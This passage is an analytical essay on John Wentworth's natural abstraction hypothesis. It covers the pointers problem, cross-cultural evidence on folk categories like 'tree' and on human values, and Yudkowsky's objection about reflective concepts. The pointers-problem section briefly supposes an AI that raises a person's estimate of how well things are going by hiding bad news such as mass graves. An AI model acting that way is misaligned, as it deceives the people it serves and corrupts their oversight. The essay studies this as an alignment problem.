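The reviewer who compared noisy labels to pointing at power outlets split "human values" into two meanings in another way. The phrase might mean what an ideal philosopher would conclude after a very long reflection. The reviewer doubted that this was a natural abstraction, since even ten examples would not be enough to recognise it. Or it might mean whatever people mean when they use the words. In that case the natural abstraction hypothesis is unnecessary, because any system that learns from human language will learn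 how people use the phrase. But people use it in contradictory ways, and the reviewer did not want to live with an AI that maximised "human values" in the sense of the average YouTube video, which would probably produce a lot of showy virtue and little real improvement. Wentworth answered that he was fairly confident only about the inputs, and much less confident about values themselves, for the reasons the reviewer had given.

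A later article about the hypothesis cited his 70% estimate. He commented that the 70% was his probability that the inputs are natural abstractions and the general hypothesis is true, and that he had since raised it to 85% or more. He was less sure that values themselves are natural, mainly because they differ so much between cultures.

The article tests the distinction with the example of liberty. People disagree about why liberty matters and how much of it to trade for other things, but they can disagree about this only because they share the concept of liberty. If the inputs were not natural, people might not understand each other well enough to disagree.

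In a discussion of an October 2022 essay on whether niceness is natural, Wentworth said he was "agnostic" about whether human values are a natural abstraction, and that *Alignment By Default* had explained the difference badly. He suspected niceness and cooperation were better candidates than "human values", though perhaps only in environments made up mostly of human minds. He considered this an empirical question and hoped researchers would settle it before anyone built a superhuman AI.

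Wentworth presents the focus on inputs as a clarification, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2020 essay. That essay compared values to a property of trees, and its plan for using the concept works only if the concept includes how people weigh things. It is safer to treat the later claim as a new, weaker claim. The rise from 70% to 85% is therefore not a rise in his confidence that AI systems will have a simple concept of human values.

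### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, published a few months after the original essay, Wentworth gives a separate reason to care about the inputs. People value things in the world but describe them with concepts in their heads, and it is unclear how an AI should identify the things from the concepts.

He imagines an AI that tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that seldom makes the news. The person doesn't notice it in the pictures and ranks that world as high as a similar one without the genocide. When pictures do show mass graves, usually in news broadcasts, the person ranks that world low. The AI may conclude that people want mass killings kept out of the news.

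The mathematical version uses an idealised person whose world model contains latent variables Z, such as trees and other people's feelings. The person's utility function u depends on these variables. Having observed O, the person chooses the action a that maximises

E[u(Z) | O, a]

This is the person's best estimate of how good things will be. But the person wants u(Z) itself to be high, and an AI could raise the estimate alone by hiding bad news. It is not obvious how an AI could raise u(Z) itself, because Z consists of variables in the person's model, and some of them may not correspond to anything outside it. For example, a person may want ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do for that person. An AI that reasons with the person's world model will share the person's mistakes, but a more accurate model may not include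 some of the things the person values.

Having the AI describe its possible actions and ask people to rank them doesn't solve this problem, because people can't foresee all the effects and may lack the concepts to understand the actions. Someone who lived before modern science could not have judged a plan that involved genetic engineering. Having the AI watch how people behave doesn't solve it either, because the AI can't learn from people's behaviour what they value about outcomes they cannot affect. If you want a stranger you will never meet to be happy, for example, none of your choices will show it.

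If the inputs are natural abstractions, part of the problem goes away. "Tree" refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, so an alien or an AI with a very different world model could still notice that examining one tree tells you something about others. The 2025 theorem on natural latents makes a similar point mathematically. Where its conditions hold, a function recovers a person's concept from the AI's variables, and that function specifies what the concept refers to in the AI's model. The concept of a ghost isn't guaranteed to refer to anything in the AI's model.

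Natural inputs also greatly narrow the search for human values. In May 2022, Wentworth said on episode 15 of the podcast AXRP (Filan 2022) that he cares about his pants, windows and trees but not much about fluctuations in quantum fields. A water bottle contains around 10²⁴ particles, but six numbers are enough to give its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid. Anyone trying to learn what people want from water bottles can ignore every rule that depends on individual particles.

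But a match between two models means only that someone could in principle build a working pointer. They would still have to find the match and then get an AI to act on it. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, a follow-up from January 2021, separates several such problems that readers had treated as one.

### What the weaker claim leaves out

Knowing the inputs leaves most questions about values open. Three yes-or-no inputs from the town's dispute (the oak stays, the clinic opens, and taxes stay low) give 2³ = 8 possible outcomes. Even if everyone agrees that adding any one of these always makes an outcome better, there are 48 ways to rank the eight outcomes from worst to best. With a fourth input, such as a quiet street, the number of rankings rises to 1,680,384.

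Premise 2 therefore contains two claims. The first is that networks have simple embeddings of the things people care about. Bau and colleagues found units for trees and tables in image generators, which is direct evidence for this claim. The second is that networks have a simple embedding of how people weigh those things. Such experiments provide very little evidence about the second claim.

A rough calculation shows how much the second claim matters. Let q be the probability that values in the narrow sense have a simple embedding, given that the inputs are natural. Ignoring the chance that networks embed values simply even if the theory is wrong, premise 2 has a probability of about 0.85 × q. To get back to the original 70%, q would have to be about 0.82, which is hardly agnostic. If q is 0.5, the result is

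0.85 × 0.5 ≈ 0.43

Multiplying this by Wentworth's 10–20% for the next step gives about 4–9% for the short term, compared with 7–14% in 2020. The 4–9% is only an illustration, because Wentworth gave no figure for q and being agnostic doesn't commit him to 0.5.

The weaker claim also makes premise 3 harder to defend. In the original argument, weak labels only had to pick out a concept of human values the network already had. If the network has only the inputs, it must also learn from the labels how to weigh them. This is easier than learning values from raw pixels, since the network only has to combine concepts it already has. But it would learn the weights from the raters' judgements and so pick up their mistakes, which the existing concept of values was supposed to prevent.

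### A concept for everyone, or for anyone who studies humans

Another participant in the October 2022 discussion pointed out that "human values are a natural abstraction" could mean two things. The first is that most civilisations, including alien ones, would form the concept independently, and that an AI would easily come to hold those values itself. The second is that anyone who studied humans would form a concept of what humans value.

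The participant compared this to shapes. Most civilisations probably have the concept of a sphere. Hardly any aliens would think of the exact shape of a human body on their own, but aliens who dealt with humans would soon have a mental shorthand for it. The participant thought human values were like the shape of the human body, which would make the first reading false and the second mostly true.

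Yudkowsky's point that other minds would probably not develop human boredom counts against only the first reading. Wentworth's argument depends only on the second, because the AI learns from data about people. The first would matter for a different plan, in which developers hope that the right training will cause an AI to develop humanlike values of its own. The second could be enough for plans in which developers find the concept inside a trained system and direct the system's planning towards it.

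The participant acknowledged that even the second reading has a gap. Human minds are messy, so a person's values may be less definite than the shape of a body, which anyone can measure. There may be several valid answers to what a person values, and several ways to combine the answers for different people. The participant hoped that human usage would narrow these down to one or a short list.

### Whether values are "a thing"

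The comparison with bodies assumes that "human values" refers to something definite. Wentworth and Lorell took up this question in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (September 2024). They start from ordinary remarks, such as someone saying they thought they wanted something but were disappointed when they tried it. Such remarks express beliefs about one's own values that can be wrong. The essay treats what people say they prefer, what they choose, and what gives them pleasure at the moment as useful evidence about their values, not as the values themselves.

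It proposes that people learn about their values from reward signals in the brain. For example, a diner tries escamoles, enjoys them and concludes that they are good. The diner then learns that escamoles are ant larvae, feels disgusted and thinks less of them. After hearing that they are healthy, the diner thinks better of them again, without any new pleasant sensation, because the diner already values health. Later the diner reflects that people have a built-in aversion to putting insects in their mouths. The disgust may come from that aversion and be weak evidence of the diner's values, so the diner partly discounts it.

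In Wentworth's early reply, "human values" referred to people's model of themselves, and the reality behind that model was a pile of evolved heuristics. In the 2024 essay, the phrase refers instead to the reality that people are trying to describe with their beliefs about their values.

Another essay from 2024, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, explains what that reality might consist of. It gives the example of a television showing a strange computer-generated object. No such object exists behind the screen, but viewers can predict the pictures much better if they treat them as views of a single object. Similarly, a person's values are "a thing" to the extent that the brain's reward signals can be described compactly as the output of one consistent valuation. The essay adds that this is an empirical claim, so if the signals cannot be described this way, people do not have values in this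 sense.

This condition is closely related to premise 2, because a predictor with limited capacity benefits from forming concepts that shorten its description of the world. But the essay includes no measurements of how well reward signals compress, and it can be hard to say which description is best. One reader gave the example of rats that dislike salt until they are deprived of it and then seek it out. Their values may have changed, or they may have valued a balanced body all along. The reply was to prefer whichever description compresses the rewards better.

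### Values and goodness

In November 2025, Wentworth wrote in *Human Values ≠ Goodness* that people still don't know what human values are, "or even whether they're A Thing at all". If they are, he thought, you can find yours by imagining things and noticing which ones make you feel a kind of yearning he called "yumminess". His examples included a great night of dancing and a mathematical theory of the internal workings of minds.

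Wentworth contrasted this with goodness, which he said he had learned from parents, teachers, religious figures, books and films. Some of its rules, such as not stealing, help people live together. Others, such as respecting one's elders, seem suspiciously convenient for parents and teachers, and some are political. He thought goodness and values overlap a great deal in loving relationships but can conflict badly elsewhere. For example, many societies have taught gay men that they should not be attracted to men. This often made them ashamed or lonely but rarely changed whom they were attracted to. He still warned against ignoring goodness, since people who do so can end up friendless, broke or in prison.

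Wentworth also described goodness as "a coherent thing", but he would not say the same of values. This complicates the 2020 argument. People constantly write down what others should value, so a network trained on text has plenty of material for learning goodness, and raters may apply the same rules when they label its answers. The labels might then pick out goodness rather than the values Wentworth had hoped they would pick out.

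Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and the brain, replied that the essay left out social norms that people have made their own. He described a 12-year-old girl who rolls her eyes when her parents tell her that kindness is a virtue, which is a norm she has not internalised. She also has a favourite way of arranging her pillows, a desire independent of norms that she has never discussed with anyone. Byrnes thought the essay in effect recognised only these two kinds of case. But the girl also loves a style of clothing because older teenagers and celebrities wear it. She wants the clothes sincerely, even though the taste comes from other people, and would be insulted if anyone called her a copycat. Byrnes also thought that Wentworth's "values" are closer to what most people call "desires".

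Wentworth accepted that norms can become values. If the girl yearns for the clothes themselves, they are part of her values, however she came to like them. If she mainly yearns for people to like her, then being liked is the value. The boundary between values and goodness therefore depends on how a person feels now, not on where the feeling came from.

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes traces compassion, spite and much of norm-following to one innate brain circuit, whose outputs include a reward for other people's approval. In the discussion of *Social drives 2*, a reader agreed that this reward could explain why people follow norms, but doubted that it was enough to explain why they punish others for breaking them. If Byrnes is right, the desire to fit in is part of human nature, and a full description of a person's values would have to mention the society around them.

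Other readers thought that yearning was the wrong test. One of them believes in helping sick friends but feels only annoyance at the thought of delivering their groceries. Another asked how the account distinguishes a gay man in a hostile society from a heroin addict. Both yearn for something their society condemns, but the addict may be right that he doesn't want to want heroin, while the gay man may be wrong to think the same about his attraction. Wentworth said elsewhere in the discussion that heroin can overwrite a person's values, and that people have good reason by their current values to avoid this. That explains why someone shouldn't start taking heroin, but it doesn't explain why an addict should stop.

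A third reader asked about a sadist who enjoys torturing animals and has learned from everyone else that it is wrong. On Wentworth's account, torture fits the sadist's values and conflicts only with goodness. Wentworth replied that the sadist would still have practical reasons to refrain, such as keeping friends. He accepted that if nearly all humans enjoyed torturing animals, by their own values they should do it. This is a strong reason to reject his definition for readers who use "human values" to mean what is morally right.

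Some readers also doubted that people could discard goodness and keep its useful parts, as he had recommended. When he defended the idea in *Rejecting goodness does not mean hammering the defect button*, one of them objected that moral codes compete for followers, so a selection of their best rules would not last unless it was also coherent enough to compete with the existing codes.

The reply most relevant to premise 2 was about trade-offs. You may feel warmly about saving your son's life and also about saving ten strangers, but according to this reader, nobody can say what you value until you consider having to choose between them. People usually make such choices after much reflection, and they draw on what their culture has concluded about similar cases. On this view, the things a person yearns for are mainly inputs to these choices, and an AI that had learned all of them could still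 choose wrongly.

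## Trees and values compared across cultures

Wentworth doubts that values themselves are a natural abstraction, mainly because they differ so much between cultures. He treats "tree" as a much safer case. Anthropologists have collected a good deal of evidence about how different societies classify plants, and psychologists have done the same for values, so the two cases can be compared.

### How natural "tree" is

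Trees are not a single evolutionary lineage. The blogger eukaryote (2021), in *There's no such thing as a tree (phylogenetically)*, points out that trees and non-trees are mixed together in the family tree of plants. Either the common ancestor of maples and mulberries was not a tree, or the common ancestor of stinging nettles and strawberries was a tree.

The tree form can also evolve repeatedly within a single genus. *Repeated long-distance dispersal and convergent evolution in hazel* reconstructs the history of the hazel genus from DNA. Its models make it only slightly more likely than not that the first hazels were shrubs. If they were, the nuclear DNA suggests that tree-shaped hazels evolved four separate times. The chloroplast DNA is much less clear.

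None of this counts heavily against Wentworth, because trees can be a natural abstraction without common ancestry, as long as some of what you learn from one tree helps you predict distant trees. Plants that compete for sunlight by growing tall face similar problems wherever they live and end up with similar solutions.

In the discussion of eukaryote's essay, Zack M. Davis pointed out that plants can resemble each other in some respects because they share ancestors and in others because they evolved the same solution separately. Each kind of resemblance produces its own clusters, and "tree" is a cluster of the second kind. Davis also mentioned Wentworth's observation that image networks learn "tree" without being specifically trained to, and wondered whether the category was less arbitrary because trees had evolved repeatedly rather than only once.

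eukaryote replied that "tree" is a meaningful category but a little arbitrary around the edges, and could not name a clear difference between a tree and a shrub. Botanists have the same trouble. *Why Be a Shrub?* cites an analysis of a plant database in which some contributors had also listed 9.2% of the tree species as shrubs. It also cites a study of 23 woody species in the South African savanna. The trees there had 2.2 stems on average and the shrubs had 13, but the researchers needed a middle group, "shrubs sometimes small trees", which had 3.6.

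In 2020 a reader raised a different worry, that an AI might represent trees in some non-human way, such as "green mass". A defender of the hypothesis answered that such a system would predict badly in autumn and winter unless it built separate models for those seasons. It would also fail to capture which facts about green trees still apply to bare ones. This is a good reason to expect a capable predictor to have a concept that covers trees all year round. It does not determine the exact boundary between trees and shrubs, because moving that boundary slightly would barely affect the predictor's accuracy.

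### Languages without a word for "tree"

If "tree" is a natural abstraction, we would expect people everywhere to have noticed it. The anthropologist Cecil Brown compared the broadest plant terms in 188 languages, and Mulcahy's *Botanical Life-Forms in European Romany* (1988) summarises the results. Some languages have no broad plant terms at all. If a language has exactly one, it is "tree", which Brown defined as a plant that is large for its environment and mostly woody. Languages add terms such as "grass", "bush" and "vine" later, and the languages of large, urban societies tend to have more of them.

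In 93 of the 188 languages (49%), one word means both "wood" and "tree". Brown argued that people usually start with a word for wood and extend it to the plants once they live far enough from nature to need a general term. Mulcahy found a similar shift in two dialects of the Kalderash Roma. A man who had travelled through rural Europe used one word for wood and trees and could name more than a dozen kinds of tree. Kalderash who had lived in a Spanish city for decades recognised few of those names. They called any tree *salka*, which meant a willow in the traveller's dialect.

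Randall and Hunn (1984), in *Do Life-Forms Evolve or Do Uses for Life?*, doubted that Brown's data could support conclusions about all languages. Brown had relied partly on dictionaries and other people's fieldwork, including Randall's on Sinama, a language of the southern Philippines. Randall had translated the Sinama word *kayu* as "trees" only as a rough reminder for readers, but Brown counted it as a word for "tree". Randall later interviewed 17 speakers in detail and concluded that Sinama probably has no such category. Speakers insisted that the plants they call *sagbot* could never be *kayu*, because *kayu* makes good firewood. Sinama very likely has a general category for vines, which does not fit Brown's sequence.

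Randall and Hunn also suspected that schools spread European categories. Sinama speakers with some schooling tended to translate *manuk-manuk* as "bird" and then debate whether a bat was a bird. Several elderly speakers with no schooling listed moths as *manuk-manuk*. A researcher who interviews mainly educated people may therefore find agreement that comes from textbooks.

However, a missing word is weak evidence of a missing concept. *Linguistic Ethnobiology* (Hunn and Brown, 2011), a chapter Brown wrote with one of his critics, describes categories that people share but do not name. Researchers identify these categories by asking people to sort cards with plant or animal names into piles. Many English speakers put dogs, wolves and coyotes together, for example, although "canine" is not an everyday word. Wentworth similarly argues that people who have never seen snow may have no concept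 of it, but would immediately recognise it as a thing if you took them somewhere snowy.

*Kayu* is a harder case, because its speakers live among trees and still seem to use a category defined partly by how people use the plants. But the category mostly contains plants an English speaker would call trees, and Randall could learn the word by talking to people. This fits a moderate version of the hypothesis, in which the world contains a limited number of useful categories and each culture picks some of them, but not the stronger version, in which everyone arrives at exactly the same concept of "tree".

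### Oaks and robins

The evidence for shared concepts is much stronger for narrower categories such as "oak" and "robin". Hunn and Brown report several attempts to count how many of these everyday kinds match exactly one scientific species:

| People and group of organisms | Kinds that match one species |
|---|---|
| Fore (Papua New Guinea), 110 kinds of bird | 85% |
| Tzeltal Maya (Mexico), plants | 61% |
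| Tzeltal Maya, animals | 44% |

The plant figure comes from the anthropologist Brent Berlin. The animal figure is low mainly because of insects and other invertebrates, which people often group by scientific genus, family or order. Agreement rises from 44% to 92% on an index that Hunn designed to account for this.

Local people sometimes classify plants more accurately than scientists do. Native American elders on the Columbia Plateau distinguished two plants that the standard botanical guide treated as one species. The elders considered the roots of one a favourite food and those of the other fit only for "groundhogs". Laboratory analysis later showed that the plants were two species. Cultural convention does not easily explain this agreement, since the elders and the laboratory used unrelated methods.

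Atran (1998), in *Folk biology and the anthropology of science*, tested how people use such categories. He and his colleagues told 12 Itzaj Maya in Guatemala and 21 people from Michigan that every member of some group had a certain property, such as susceptibility to a disease. They then asked whether all, a few or none of the members of a broader group would have it too. Participants in both places were fairly willing to generalise from, say, red oaks to all oaks, but much less willing to generalise from oaks to all trees.

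The Michigan result is more surprising, because Americans know little about individual kinds of tree. In another study that Atran cites, American students on a nature walk called 75% of the tree species they saw simply "tree". Yet people who know this little about trees still expect the important biological facts to be about oaks and beeches.

People can share categories without meaning the same thing by the words for them. Stringer (2024), in *Folkbiology in Endangered Languages*, argues that people everywhere rank living things in similar ways but attach very different meanings to the names. Dogon healers in Mali, for example, consult trees about the forest, and some Dogon believe that kapok trees walk about and talk to each other at night. A botanist and a Dogon healer could agree on which trees are kapoks but hold very different beliefs about them.

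"Oak" would therefore have been a stronger example for Wentworth than "tree". "Human values" is at least as broad as "tree", so it is more likely than "oak" to have similarly unclear boundaries.

### Logs, saplings and plastic Christmas trees

One reader of the 2020 essay turned the problem of fuzzy edges into a prediction about two networks trained on different data, ideally with different designs. Researchers would find the part of each network that represents "tree", then show both networks logs, saplings, petrified trees and sparkly plastic Christmas trees. The reader expected the networks to disagree often and widely about how much of a tree each object was.

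Nobody seems to have published exactly this test. The closest is an experiment on image classifiers by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019). They made pictures whose shape and texture suggested different answers, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People nearly always answered "cat". When a standard network trained on ordinary photographs chose one of the two answers, it chose the shape answer about 22% of the time. The researchers then trained a network of the same design on the photographs repainted in random artistic styles, which made texture useless as a clue. That network chose the shape answer about 81% of the time.

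So two networks of the same design can agree about ordinary cats and disagree sharply about strange ones because they learned from different pictures. This supports the reader's prediction only indirectly, because Geirhos and colleagues did not test trees and trained their networks on labelled images, whereas Wentworth's argument concerns networks that learn by prediction. Networks that learn from video, or from far more varied data, might agree more about odd cases.

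Such disagreements rarely matter for trees, but the odd cases in values are often the ones people most want settled. Nearly everyone agrees that it is wrong to kill a healthy neighbour for money, but people disagree about euthanasia, abortion and killing animals for food. An AI's concept of human values could match ours in every ordinary situation and still lead it to answers on these issues that many people would find appalling.

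### Which values people share

Atran observes that how people classify plants and animals varies less across cultures than how they divide up social groups. Wentworth's doubt about values is based on a similar impression. The survey evidence suggests that values do vary across cultures, but less than many people assume.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz did the best-known work comparing values across cultures, beginning with *Universals in the Content and Structure of Values* (1992). He asked people in 20 countries, mostly teachers and students, to rate 56 values, such as freedom, wealth and social justice, as guiding principles in their lives. The scale ran from −1, for values they opposed, to 7, for supremely important ones. He then looked at which ratings tended to rise and fall together.

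The values fell into ten groups, which Schwartz arranged in a circle. People who prize the values in one group also tend to prize those in neighbouring groups, such as helping friends and respecting tradition. Groups on opposite sides conflict, so people who care a great deal about wealth and authority tend to care less about equality. Roughly the same circle appeared in most of the countries, although neighbouring groups sometimes merged.

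This is evidence for the reply that cultures must already share the concept of liberty to disagree about it. If the translations of "freedom" had meant unrelated things in different languages, they would not have kept appearing beside independence and creativity. The circle also provides a little more than a list of inputs, because it describes which values people find hard to pursue together.

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched anthropologists' written records of 60 societies for judgements of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting other people's property. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk islands in Micronesia, where people admired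 open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of the owner.

Curry and colleagues think these rules recur because every society faces the same problems of cooperation. If they are right, different societies could have arrived at moral rules separately, as they could have with the concept of a tree. The study is much weaker evidence about what people do when the rules conflict. A society that approves of both helping relatives and dividing things fairly still has to decide whether an official may give a job to a cousin.

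Both studies are also open to the objections that Randall and Hunn raised about plants. The teachers and students Schwartz surveyed may have learned some of their ideas about freedom and equality at school. Curry and colleagues relied on outsiders' descriptions, and an anthropologist who writes that people value "fairness" may be giving only a rough translation, as Randall did with *kayu*.

### How people rank them

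People can agree about which things are good and still disagree about which matter most. In *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures* (2001), Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared how people rank values, using representative or nearly representative samples from 13 countries, teachers from 56 and students from 54. On average, people put kindness to those close to them, independence, and concern for everyone's welfare at the top, and power, tradition and excitement at the bottom. In 83% of the samples, the local ranking had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the worldwide one, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

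That is a lot of agreement for something that supposedly varies wildly, but it leaves room for differences that matter. Suppose one country ranks the ten groups of values exactly as the world does, except that it exchanges the first and the fifth. The rank correlation is still

1 − (6 × 32) / (10 × 99) ≈ 0.81

A country could therefore care more about obeying rules than about being kind to friends and family and still count as close to the worldwide ranking.

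Ronald Fischer and Schwartz then asked how much people's priorities vary between countries and how much they vary within them. *Whose Differences in Value Priorities?* (2011) used three large sets of surveys with about 169,000 respondents in total. Only around a tenth of the variation was between countries. Conformity values came closest to the usual picture of culture, in which members of a society agree with each other and differ from outsiders.

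If a tenth of the variation in values is between countries, knowing which country a stranger comes from reduces your typical error in guessing how highly they rate a value by only about 5%, since √0.9 ≈ 0.95. The real share is probably somewhat higher, because careless survey answers add to the measured variation within countries. If half of the variation within countries were noise of this kind, the share between countries would rise to 0.10 / 0.55, or about 18%, and most of the variation would still be among people in the same country.

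These results weaken Wentworth's reason for doubt, since culture is a smaller obstacle than he suggested. But they also raise a new doubt, because individuals differ a great deal and a single summary of what humans value would miss most of those differences.

### Whether some choices reveal the rest

An AI could capture these differences by learning a separate summary for each person. The redundancy condition, that you can work out a natural latent from any part of what it summarizes, would then apply to one person's choices. If the values of Ana, the neighbour who wanted to keep the old oak, are a natural latent over her choices, two separate batches of those choices should each reveal the same values.

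Psychologists have argued about a closely related question for decades. Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968) reviewed studies that had observed the same people in different situations. Correlations between a person's behaviour in one situation and in another seldom exceeded 0.30, so the first usually accounted for no more than 9% of the variation in the second. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. The correlations between different tests of honesty averaged only a little over 0.2, so whether a child copied answers in class was a poor predictor of whether the same child would keep someone else's money.

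Seymour Epstein replied in *The Stability of Behavior* (1979) that single actions are a poor measure of anything, and that averages over many days are far more consistent. A standard formula shows why. If any two actions have a correlation of r, the averages of two separate batches of n actions have a correlation of

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.3, this gives 0.81 for batches of 10 and 0.96 for batches of 50. Any large batch therefore reveals a person's general tendency, much as many flips reveal a coin's bias.

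Even so, the tendency does not determine individual choices. With the same r, an average over 50 actions correlates at only about 0.54 with the next action and accounts for about 29% of its variation. An AI that knew Ana's general tendencies very well could still be wrong about the oak. Behaviour is also an imperfect guide to values, because people act out of habit, fear and tiredness as well as from what they care about.

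Mischel later proposed that much of the apparent inconsistency has a pattern. *Intraindividual Stability in the Organization and Patterning of Behavior* (1994), which he wrote with Yuichi Shoda and Jack Wright, reports how children at a summer camp reacted in five kinds of situation, such as being teased by another child or warned by an adult. Two children could be equally aggressive overall, but one would lash out mainly when teased by another child and the other mainly when warned by an adult. These patterns were fairly stable over the summer.

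An average misses such patterns, so it fails the other condition for a natural latent, mediation. Even if you know how aggressive a child is in general, seeing how the child reacts to one episode of teasing helps you predict the reaction to the next. To meet the condition, a summary would have to record how a person responds to each kind of situation. An AI could probably learn much of this by watching someone for long enough, but it would have no record of responses to kinds of situation that never came up.

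## Whether a mind without human feelings can learn the concept

People can identify a tree without feeling anything about it, but they seem to rely on their feelings when they judge that a joke was cruel or a punishment unfair. If the concept of human values depends on such feelings, an AI without them might not learn it, however much data it had.

### Concepts formed by reward

A reader of *Alignment By Default* raised this objection in 2020. The reader accepted that a system trained to predict, and too small to track every detail, would form mostly natural abstractions. But people and animals also learn which actions bring reward, and much of this learning doesn't make their predictions more accurate. The reader expected it to produce a jumble of rules of thumb for different situations, unless the learner had enormous computing power.

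On this view, people formed the concept "tree" to predict the world, but "human values" is mainly a *reward abstraction*, a concept that developed because it helped people get what their brains reward. The reader suspected that only minds with the same rewards can easily understand such a concept. If so, "human values" could pass Wentworth's quick test for a natural abstraction merely because people have similar brains. The reader also thought that the comparison with a tree's branching pattern weakened Wentworth's case, because branches are chaotic.

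Wentworth replied that branches look chaotic because the timing of each split is effectively random. The distribution of branch lengths, counts and angles is fairly simple, and is one of the main things that make a species recognisable. Suppose every twig splits into two, each about 70% as long as its parent and at an angle of about 30°, with some random variation. After ten rounds the tree has 1,024 twigs at its tips. Two such trees will not match twig for twig, but the same few numbers describe both. According to Wentworth, the natural abstraction is this distribution, not the position of any particular twig.

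Human values may not have such a short summary, though. A tree applies one rule over and over, but evolution may have given people a thousand different rules, rather than a few rules with random variation. Premise 2 doesn't require the rules to be few, however. If people everywhere share roughly the same jumble of rules, then you can learn about some people by studying others, and learning the jumble would help a system predict people.

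A predictor can also learn a concept without sharing the purpose for which people invented it. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on how AI systems might represent the world, gives the example of a chess pawn. Nobody would form the concept "pawn" by studying pieces of wood unless they already had the game in mind. But an AI that had to predict chess players would need the concept, whether or not it cared about winning. Chess is much easier to learn than human values, though, because its rules are short.

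### Yudkowsky's reflective concepts

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (June 2024), Wentworth looked for the one difference in belief that best explained why Yudkowsky was so much more pessimistic than he was. His best guess was that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. He quoted a 2022 list of dangers in which Yudkowsky called AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and wrote that what is inside it was very unlikely to translate into human terms.

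Yudkowsky's reply was more moderate. He would not be surprised if an AI had distinct thoughts about electrons, since that concept helps predict the natural world. He expected less agreement between humans and AIs on concepts about actions and what one can do with things. He expected the least agreement on *reflective concepts*, which he thought included human values, because their boundaries depend partly on the mind that holds them.

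One of Yudkowsky's examples was "easy to understand". How easy a book is to understand depends on the reader as well as the book. An AI might have nothing like effort, and so no concept of easiness. It might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method works on them. Yudkowsky allowed that "easy to understand" may be general enough for an AI to have some matching concept anyway. But he thought most people fail to notice when a concept depends on their own minds, and treat its boundary as a feature of the outside world. He separately doubted that developers can reliably aim an AI at any goal they choose, and guessed that this doubt accounted for more of the disagreement.

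*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* ranks concepts differently from Yudkowsky. It predicts that everyday concepts such as "dog" and "table" will stay recognisable as AI improves, because there may be no better way to pick out dogs than by the features people use. But physicists have replaced their basic concepts many times since ancient Greece, and an AI with more than human ability may well replace them again. In that case "electron" could be one of the first shared concepts to disappear. Yudkowsky's ranking therefore doesn't follow just from an AI not being human, and it needs to be tested.

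### Apples, marriages and explanations

Someone in the discussion asked which concepts are reflective in Yudkowsky's sense. Another participant listed "easy to understand" and "appealing" as reflective, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as not reflective.

"Marriage" is a surprising choice because its boundary depends on how much weight a person gives to religion and to law. A third participant pointed out that a couple may have both a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce. A priest might say they were never married, while someone who goes by the law would say they were. But the priest and a lawyer can each apply the other's test without changing their mind about what marriage really is.

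Something similar works for "easy to understand", which doesn't specify who has to understand. Whether something is easy for a ten-year-old to understand is a fact about ten-year-olds, and a teacher can judge it without finding the material difficult. One participant argued that every reflective concept on the list can be spelled out in this way. Someone who met intelligent aliens could learn to predict what the aliens find easy, what they value and what they consider ethical, without consulting their own reactions.

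The gap can still cause trouble because people use these words without saying whose mind they mean. An AI told to keep its plans "easy to understand" might make them easy for itself to understand rather than for people.

Values are also harder to spell out than reading difficulty. Many things people want are states of their own minds, such as happiness and freedom from pain. People also want some control over their own futures. A robot that wants only to reduce the amount of blue in the world has no such wants, and you could describe its goal almost entirely in terms of things outside it. To describe what people mean by "pain", you would need many facts about human bodies and brains.

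Yudkowsky's objection creates a problem for Wentworth's later, weaker claim that only the *inputs* to human values are natural abstractions. An AI could recognise some inputs, such as trees and water bottles, from the outside. But happiness and pain are among the most important inputs, and the objection applies to them as much as to how people weigh the inputs.

### What predicting people requires

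One participant replied to Yudkowsky that human behaviour also depends on what goes on inside people, so anything that predicts people, or things they strongly affect, such as elections, has to model their inner workings. The participant expected that model to represent values as fairly explicit variables, because predicting people by treating them as if they pursue goals takes little computation. With less confidence, the participant expected the model to include what a person would come to value after more thought, because it is often possible, and useful, to guess such things as what a young cousin will care about as an adult.

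A critic objected that what people pursue often differs from what they say they value. The participant answered that a predictor needs to represent both, because people's beliefs about their own values affect what they do. Knowing which ideal someone is struggling to describe also helps with prediction, just as knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps you predict students' mistakes.

These arguments assume a predictor with limited resources. As an example of a predictor without such limits, Wentworth described an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. Like the molecule-level simulation in his 2020 essay, it could predict people without using any human concepts. It could answer an exam without thinking about what the questions meant, by working out which marks on the paper would cause the examiner to award points. Wentworth doesn't expect anyone to build such a machine.

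Another participant suspected that human concepts would become inadequate much sooner. On this view, human concepts contain some error, and any system that predicts the world much better than people do has to use different ones. It would not itself think in human terms, but it could still understand people, much as a historian can work out what a medieval doctor would have prescribed without believing in the four humours.

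Wentworth answered Yudkowsky about a year and a half after the original exchange. He agreed that an AI would not use "easy to understand" in its own thinking the way people do. But he thought, without being confident, that "easy for a *human* to understand" might still be a natural concept for any mind that models humans. If so, people could use such concepts for alignment, as long as they did not expect the AI to care about them automatically.

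He also thought the first uses of a powerful AI should not require many reflective concepts, because he mainly wanted it for hard science and engineering. That might avoid Yudkowsky's problem, but it would give up what made the original path attractive, which was an AI that pursued human values itself and could be trusted to design its successors.

### If the concepts do not match

Wentworth put the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about alien concepts at "maybe about 10-20%". He wrote that if Yudkowsky is right, a 99% probability of doom would seem entirely reasonable to him.

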